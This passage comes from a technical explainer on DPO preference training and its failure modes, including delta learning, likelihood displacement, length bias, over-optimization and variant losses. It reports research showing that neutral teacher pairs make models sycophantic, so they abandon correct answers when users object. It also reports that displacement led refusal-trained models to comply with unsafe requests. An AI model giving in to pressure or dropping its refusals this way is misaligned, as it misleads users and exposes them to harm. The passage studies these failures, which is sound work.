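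To find out how large the gap needs to be, the team made datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model. The trained model's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve.

The quality of the chosen response still matters when it is low. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the gain was smaller than the quality gap between the paired responses would predict. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own, better ones added little. Two datasets, in which responses from the 72B model were chosen over responses from the 32B or 14B model, made the model worse. Training on them made both the chosen and the rejected responses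 less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does particular harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy then learns to avoid good behaviour.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Here a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the ideal direction. Teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away from the ideal, so their components along it are 0.59 and 0.31. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two directions. That difference has a component of 0.28 towards the ideal, and this component is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate.

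The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and rarely make those worse. For a student that is already 80% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. This result assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Two real language models can differ in systematic habits as well as in accuracy, and the proof does not show that those habits are harmless.

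In preference pairs for reasoning tasks, the preferred and rejected responses can differ in more than whether their answers are correct. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on four sets of pairs from the same math problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers. Each set improved the model's math score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one worked best, but even the reverse helped a little. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. They had a model rate the reasoning in each pair and found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in quality could match or beat training on all 16,500.

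### The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct

The Allen Institute for AI combined judged pairs with delta learning for Olmo 3 Instruct, the general chat model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The model's preference data contain about 260,000 prompts covering chat, precise instructions, mathematics, code, science and safety. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides the 7B model's data into three parts. In about 125,000 pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, whose responses came from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations in which only the last response differs.

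At first, the judged pairs gave no better results than the old data from OLMo 2, the previous generation, even though the developers had used a newer judge and newer models. They suspected that nearly all the models in the pool were now good, which left little contrast between responses. They then included responses from weak models in every set and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The table shows averages over nine tests for a development version of the 7B model.

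| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and models | 55.4 |
| … with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| … and the lowest-scoring response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Combining the two sources probably works because they improve different skills. Training on delta learning pairs alone gave a higher score on MATH than training on the best judged pairs (79.1 against 72.6), but a lower score on following precise instructions (78.6 against 82.3).

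Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and adding more programming prompts made the model worse at programming. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer responses.

### When style gives the teacher away

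If the same model writes every chosen response, its habits become clues to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how useful such a clue is. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, then someone looking only at that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

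$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If a larger model writes the preferred responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while a smaller model writes the rejected responses and uses them in 30%, guessing from bullet points alone whether a response was preferred is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this accuracy. Using a varied pool of models does, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response.

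Curci and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset for a 1B OLMo 2 model, in which a judge ranked responses from many models. Training on the original data raised the model's average over four tests by 4.8 points. When they replaced the responses with those from a single pair of models, the average change across the pairs they tried was −0.1 points. For two such pairs, they trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K problems by formatting alone, such as bold text and hash marks. It scored 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

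They then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Three of the four models they trained had a better average result with this data than with single pairs, but the average remained well below that with judged data.

These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' findings, which matched the results of judged data using a single pair, on both Tülu-3-8B and a 7B OLMo 2 model. The two teams used different starting models, teachers and settings, so the reason is unclear. Training settings alone can matter a lot. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a model at first became less accurate when trained on the delta learning pairs made for Olmo 3's reasoning model. DPO worked after the model's developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work evenly among parts of the network. The evidence for formatting as a shortcut is also indirect, since Curci and colleagues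 did not retrain with the formatting differences removed.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues found that a pair of teachers can pass on sycophantic agreement, which is more serious than formatting. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that every model in the study had answered correctly. After the model answered, the user challenged it with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 messages.

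For Olmo-3-7B, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. To find the cause, the researchers trained the SFT model on each main part of the preference data separately. Training on the judged pairs gave a rate of 21.1%, and training on the delta learning pairs gave 38.1%, although the figure in the paper's main text is 35%.

Next, they had nine models from three families write new responses to the delta learning prompts, and trained 15 versions of Olmo-3-7B on different pairs of these teachers. The best predictor of a trained model's sycophancy was the logarithm of the chosen teacher's rate divided by the rejected teacher's. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). Five of the 15 pairs show the pattern:

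| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | 6.7% and 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The trained model's sycophancy depended on the rejected teacher as well as the chosen one. OLMo-2-7B gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B, but using it as the chosen teacher produced a much less sycophantic model, because the rejected teacher in its pair also gave in often. The OLMo 2 pairs also help to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size. In most pairs the larger model was more sycophantic, but in these the smaller one was, and the trained model was more sycophantic when the smaller model's responses were chosen.

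Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pair cut the rate to 0.6%, but this isn't a practical fix because accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56% to 39%. Accuracy fell partly because many responses no longer contained a clear answer.

Tülu-3-8B showed a similar effect. Its SFT version had a rate of 11.4%, and DPO on the original judged data lowered this to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

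The contrast between good and bad responses seems to account for most of the effect. SFT on only the chosen responses in Olmo 3's preference data raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, so those responses have some influence by themselves, but this was less than half of the rise under DPO. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

DPO made the model more likely to give in when the user challenged its answer in general terms, but not when the user named a particular wrong answer, as in "But isn't the answer B?" The SFT model already gave in to that kind of challenge 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the DPO model.

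### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues found no pairs that reward giving in to the user, which would have been the obvious explanation. Only 4% of the data are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of these, and both responses then comply, with the chosen one simply better written. A model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the data appear to discourage sycophancy.

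The researchers then looked for subtler traces. One method compares the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then finds the pairs whose responses differ in a similar way. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs the method ranked highest eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 made little difference.

Another method, logit-linear selection, scores each preference pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. With other settings, the difference was under three percentage points.

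The trait therefore appears to be spread thinly across the delta learning data. Training on 10,000 random pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, 50,000 gave 27.3%, and 75,000 gave 31.1%, about the same as the full dataset. A filter would have to discard most of the data to have much effect.

### What the log-ratio explains

Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, and that someone has to guess which of two unlabelled responses is the chosen one. Either C wrote $y_1$ and R wrote $y_2$, or the other way round. Comparing the probabilities of these two possibilities gives

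$$P(y_1\text{ chosen}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The policy that fits the labels best is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula has no term for quality, so the policy becomes more likely to write whatever C writes more often than R does, even if C rarely writes it.

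This is how a trained model can become more sycophantic than either teacher. A rough illustration treats the average rates as the probabilities in a single conversation. Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B gives in 0.6% of the time, so the ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller's is about 23 for giving in and 0.87 for standing firm. If the policy starts out giving in 12.5% of the time and β is 1, the formula raises that rate to about 79%, whereas copying Qwen3-32B perfectly would raise it only to 13.6%.

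But the formula applies to the prompts in the training data, and hardly any of those contain a user who objects. Sycophancy appears only if the effect carries over to new situations. This can happen because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts. If the weight changes that make its everyday responses more like C's and less like R's also affect how it reacts to pressure, each pair can make it slightly more sycophantic, even when neither response in the pair is sycophantic. Blank and colleagues' correlation supports this account, but they did not identify which weight changes are responsible.

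### Auditing preference data

Reading the pairs, or having a model read them, can catch overt problems such as broken links, but it would not have caught this one. An auditor also needs to know which model wrote each response and how those models behave. For a dataset with many teachers, Blank and colleagues average the teachers' sycophancy rates, weighting each teacher by how many chosen or rejected responses it wrote. The judged half of Olmo 3's data fit the same trend when they measured it this way. They recommend choosing teachers with similar rates, which in practice probably means using a judge and a large pool of models. The trained model also needs testing after each stage of training, because a developer can only compare teachers on traits that someone has thought to measure.

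A newer approach tries to infer the trait from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used logit-linear selection to pick, from about 740,000 ordinary pairs, 25,000 that would make a model sycophantic or malicious. Its method, SALVE, then recovered written prompts that reflected the hidden trait. This could help auditors who don't know what to look for. However, the researchers chose those pairs to carry a trait, whereas the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data is spread so widely that the same kind of selection could barely concentrate it.

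The evidence so far comes from small open models, because few developers publish both their preference data and the versions of a model from each stage of training. Blank and colleagues trained only Olmo and Tülu models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and tested them on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Curci and colleagues also trained no model with more than 8 billion weights. DPO has improved a larger model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, raising its score from 74.4 to 86.6 on MATH and from 42.2 to 69.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Blank and colleagues did not test whether that model also became more sycophantic.

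## How DPO training goes wrong, and the losses that try to repair it

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't directly limit how unlikely the chosen response becomes, how long responses grow or how large the margin gets. Researchers have linked several failures to this, and most of their repairs change the loss.

### Likelihood displacement

Take again the pair from the first worked example, with β at 0.1, and compare two possible results of training:

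| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −19 | −21 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Policy B | −23 | −25 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

Policy B is a twentieth as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, yet its loss is as low as policy A's. Policy B makes both responses in the pair less likely, so the total probability of all other responses must rise.

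In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, such as paraphrases of them, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To find the simplest case in which the chosen answer's probability falls, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After SFT on the chosen answers, they applied DPO to one randomly picked prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in each run, averaged over the ten prompts.

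| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Contrary answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, as when Yes was preferred over No, the chosen answer still became less probable, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same answer. Earlier work had attributed displacement to small models, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. None of these can be necessary, since displacement also occurred when training used a single prompt, one-token answers and no SFT.

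This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector, which is high when the two point the same way. To widen the gap between the scores of No and Never, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, which is mostly their negative meaning.

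Suppose for simplicity that each word's vector is a single number, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. No minus Never is 1, so training raises the hidden value, which raises the score of Yes the most. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, raising the hidden value by 2 changes them to about 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. The loss improves because No goes from 17 times as likely as Never to about 126 times as likely, but the model now usually answers Yes.

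For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the model's representations of two responses are, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means greater similarity, for which the theory predicts more displacement.

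They tested the prediction on UltraFeedback by training models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the range of scores. The higher a set's scores, the less favorable the change in the likelihood of its chosen responses, with no exceptions among the five sets. Training on the highest-scoring set made chosen responses much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring set made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

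### Training a model to refuse made it comply

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each request in the SORRY-Bench safety test, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

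After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out test requests. The goal of staying helpful can't explain the result, because the researchers were training the models only to refuse. A mismatch between the data and the model can't explain it either, because each model was trained on responses it had written itself.

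The problem was that both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. As in the No-over-Never case, training on two similar refusals made both less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

One common repair adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response:

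$$-\log\sigma(m)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The margin m is the same as in DPO, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The new term breaks the tie between policies A and B because A's chosen response has the higher log-probability. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did.

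Filtering probably worked better because it removes the pairs that cause the damage, while an added SFT term works against their effect but leaves them in the data. The remaining pairs also tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, which is the contrast the model was supposed to learn. However, filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

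*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of near-duplicates in UltraFeedback. In one pair, both responses are "Female." In another, the only difference is whether the answer calls Dan "the protagonist". Its repair keeps such pairs but multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1. With f at 0.75, the margins of policies A and B are no longer equal. A's is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.325, and B's is −0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.225, so the loss is lower for A.

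Yang and colleagues proved that this change raises the chosen response's probability whenever updates that make the rejected response more likely also make the chosen one more likely. This condition held for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs for a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. But the change usually narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so they recommend keeping f close to 1.

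The log-probability of chosen responses can fall even when training is going well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has often just finished SFT on the chosen responses, so they resemble samples from it. Averaged over samples from the reference model, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is minus a KL divergence, which cannot be positive. Any movement of the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of such responses. In their experiments, win rates rose as the log-probability began to fall, and dropped only after it had fallen further. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction training. A developer who sees this drop in log-probability should read what the model now writes, especially if the data include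 many pairs of similar responses on a sensitive subject.

### Overfitting to one-sided preferences

A different failure comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If everyone prefers the first response to the second, no finite reward difference z fits, because σ(z) reaches 1 only as z goes to infinity. The best policy for an infinite difference never writes the second response, however large β is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the KL penalty getting weaker as preferences become more certain.

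Preferences look certain in most datasets because each pair has only one label. Even if 80% of people would choose the first response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time. In classic RLHF, developers regularize the reward model, which accidentally gives some protection because the model underfits such data and gives finite rewards. DPO skips this step, so it loses that protection.

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

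$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The gap h is the DPO margin before multiplication by β. IPO sets a target for h, which is 5 when β is 0.1. If h reaches 7, the DPO loss is 0.40 and would fall further if the gap widened, whereas the IPO loss is 4 and would fall if the gap shrank back towards 5.

The two losses also respond differently to disagreement. For a single pair with many judges, setting the slope of each average loss to zero gives a best gap of $\log(p/(1-p))/\beta$ for DPO and $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ for IPO, where p is the share who prefer the first response. With β at 0.1:

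| Share preferring the first response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

A gap of 13.9 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about a million, so DPO's optimum is already extreme at 80%.

Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference with three responses, a, b and c. They used one comparison of each pair, and a beat both others while b beat c. At every strength of penalty they tried, DPO ended up always choosing a. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These were toy problems, with three adjustable numbers in place of a language model.

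*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that when each pair has one label, IPO's target is the same for every pair. IPO therefore pushes the two responses too far apart if one is only slightly better, and stops too early if one is much better.

### Responses that keep getting longer

People tend to prefer longer responses, though not by much in the data that the original DPO paper used. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model on each dataset. The models' responses were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and were longer still with a smaller β.

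Most of this happened early. A tenth of the way through the first pass over the dialogue data, responses had nearly doubled in length and the win rate was at its peak. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. GPT-4 was the judge, so the early peak may partly reflect its bias towards long responses. This could explain why the original DPO paper found that dialogue training stopped helping after a few hundred steps.

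Imitating the training data can't explain responses twice as long as those in the data, so Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. The policy had learned a weak connection between length and quality, and relied on it far more outside the range of its training data.

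Their repair starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a cost of α per token from the reward. The same derivation that leads to DPO then gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\alpha(n_w-n_l)\big)$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Training therefore learns less from pairs in which length might explain the preference.

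At the same β, the penalty made responses much shorter without significantly changing their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. When models were compared at equal response lengths, which is fairer, those with the penalty and a small β had win rates nearly 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than ordinary DPO with a large β. After two passes through the dialogue data, the model with the penalty had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and wrote responses almost half as long.

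*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss calculates a response's likelihood, so that extra length counts for less. It reports responses 10–40% shorter, with better results.

### Over-optimization

In classic RLHF, a policy can keep gaining reward while its responses get worse. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the dataset's summaries at four points during training and at the end.

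Win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, reached a peak and then fell. With a small β, many runs were at their best after a quarter of the data, so a single complete pass was already too much. The results fit a curve that other researchers had found for classic RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is response quality, approximated here by the GPT-4 win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. While d is small, the first term dominates and quality rises. The slope is a − b − b log d, so quality peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and then declines.

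Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer therefore can't find the peak in win rate by watching the loss. It is more reliable to judge sampled responses at several points during training and keep the best version.

The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, and larger models held up better. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and it showed little or no over-optimization with the 6.9B model. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument beyond toy problems. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent the decline, so growing length can't be the only cause. The decline occurs partly because many policies fit the same pairs equally well, including some that give high probability to responses outside the data.

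A more recent repair, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), divides the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then combines the policies pessimistically, so that a response gets a high probability only if they agree on it. An accidental pattern in one part of the data is unlikely to appear in all the others. The paper proves that, for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the data need to cover only one good policy well, whereas the equivalent guarantee for DPO requires data that cover every policy. The method takes several training runs instead of DPO's one.

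### Changing the reference model or the pairs

Three well-known variants change what DPO needs as well as how it behaves.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model, while a chatbot generates text from the policy's probabilities alone. They found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average as the reward and drops the reference model. It also adds a target margin, γ, by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

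Dividing by length matters because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Suppose that a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and a rejected response of 50 tokens has −60. The rejected response has the higher total but the lower average per token, at −1.2 compared with −1.0. With β at 2, the chosen response leads by 0.4, which is 0.1 short of the target margin if γ is 0.5. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote longer and worse responses. SimPO's loss has no term to keep the policy near its starting point, so the method depends on a low learning rate and varied data to do that.

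Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs of responses. Each training example is one response labeled good or bad, for instance by a user's thumbs up or down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. In KTO, that point is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training aims to put the log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, above that point for good responses and below it for bad ones.

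Unlike DPO, KTO also makes almost no update on a response labelled good if the response is far below the reference point. When the input to the logistic function is −3, the update has a weight of 0.045, compared with a maximum of 0.25. DPO gives a weight of 0.95 to a pair misranked by 3 on the same scale. KTO is therefore less sensitive to mistaken labels, but it may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

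ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, merges SFT and preference training into one stage and needs no reference model. The main term of its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. A smaller term compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities.

The table gives each loss for one example. In it, r is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, h is the gap $r_w-r_l$, ℓ is a response's log-probability under the policy, $\bar\ell$ is that log-probability averaged per token, z is KTO's reference point and o is the log-odds.

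| Method | Loss | Changed assumption | Pairs? | Reference model? | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| IPO | $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | The gap should have a fixed target | Yes | Yes | Overfitting to near-certain preferences |
| KTO | good: $1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))$; bad: $1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))$ | A label for one response is enough | No | Yes | Scarce pairs, wrong labels |
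| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | SFT and preferences fit in one stage | Yes | No | Cost of separate stages |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma)$ | Reward is the average log-probability | Yes | No | Length bias, mismatch with generation |
| DPO with likelihood term | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\lambda\ell_w$ | The chosen response should stay likely | Yes | Yes | Likelihood displacement |

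A loss that repairs one failure may not prevent another. Razin and colleagues also saw likelihood displacement with IPO. Sycophancy rose under several of these losses when the preference pairs were biased toward it.

### Whether the variants beat DPO

In 2024, Meng and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. The table shows some of their results for two 7B Mistral models, one they fine-tuned themselves and one its developer had already trained as an assistant. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical requests. CPO is a variant with a likelihood term but no reference model.

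| Method | Own SFT model, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Ready-made assistant, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Ready-made assistant, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO with length penalty | 17.4 | 27.3 | 16.1 |
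| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

IPO, KTO and ORPO all score lower than DPO on AlpacaEval, and only SimPO scores clearly higher. But on Arena-Hard, CPO scores highest and DPO is near the bottom. On MT-Bench, the methods score almost the same.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found a different ranking. When they trained the SFT version of Zephyr-β on UltraFeedback, the KTO model scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. In other tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. They still conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

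Newer comparisons have not settled the question. In 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons of responses, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, June 2026) compared DPO with SimPO, AlphaDPO and a new method, DPOP. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that adjusts the target margin for each pair.

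The abbreviation is unfortunate, because DPOP already stood for DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues that counters likelihood displacement. Sun's DPOP, DPO with penalization, uses a third response, the one the reference model writes when it always picks the most likely token. If the policy still finds the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, the loss also lowers the probability of this third response. The results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

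| Method | Llama 3 8B: raw win rate | Llama 3 8B: length-controlled | Gemma 2 9B: raw win rate | Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5 | 41.8 | 70.4 | 66.9 |
| SimPO | 37.7 | 44.0 | 66.1 | 73.1 |
| AlphaDPO | 33.1 | 41.5 | 65.3 | 74.9 |
| Sun's DPOP | 47.6 | 46.4 | 73.8 | 78.2 |

DPO beats SimPO and AlphaDPO on raw win rate for both models. On length-corrected win rate, SimPO beats DPO on both models, but AlphaDPO beats it only on Gemma. Whether these older variants improve on DPO therefore depends largely on how much of DPO's advantage comes from longer responses.

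Sun's method leads on both measures, but Sun ranked its settings by their scores on the same test, which tends to inflate the best score. On Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5 with length control, slightly below SimPO. On Gemma, all top five settings beat the other methods.

In each of these studies, the researchers tested their own method and found that it did better on their main measures. Tuning can easily produce such differences. Meng and colleagues call it crucial for every method they tried, including DPO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. The case for a variant is strongest when it targets a failure that the developer has measured. For example, a developer could use SimPO or a length penalty if responses grow too long, or KTO if the only data are ratings of single responses.

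## DPO compared with reinforcement learning from a reward model

DPO does not use a reward model or sample new responses during training, as RLHF does. In theory, it performs as well as RLHF if the preference data cover every possible response and the models can represent any preference. But real preference data cover only a tiny part of what a model could write. Most controlled comparisons since 2024 have found that training on newly sampled responses works better, although the size of the advantage varies a lot.

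### What the DPO loss leaves open

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares all the policies that minimize the DPO loss on a given dataset with all those that PPO could reach by fitting a reward model perfectly to the same data and then optimizing perfectly against it. The paper proves that the DPO set includes every policy in the PPO set, as well as some that PPO could not reach under these conditions.

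The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. A policy that is optimal for a reward model has a DPO loss equal to the reward model's loss, so if one loss is as low as possible, the other is too.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses. The data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second.

| | First | Second | Third |
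|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
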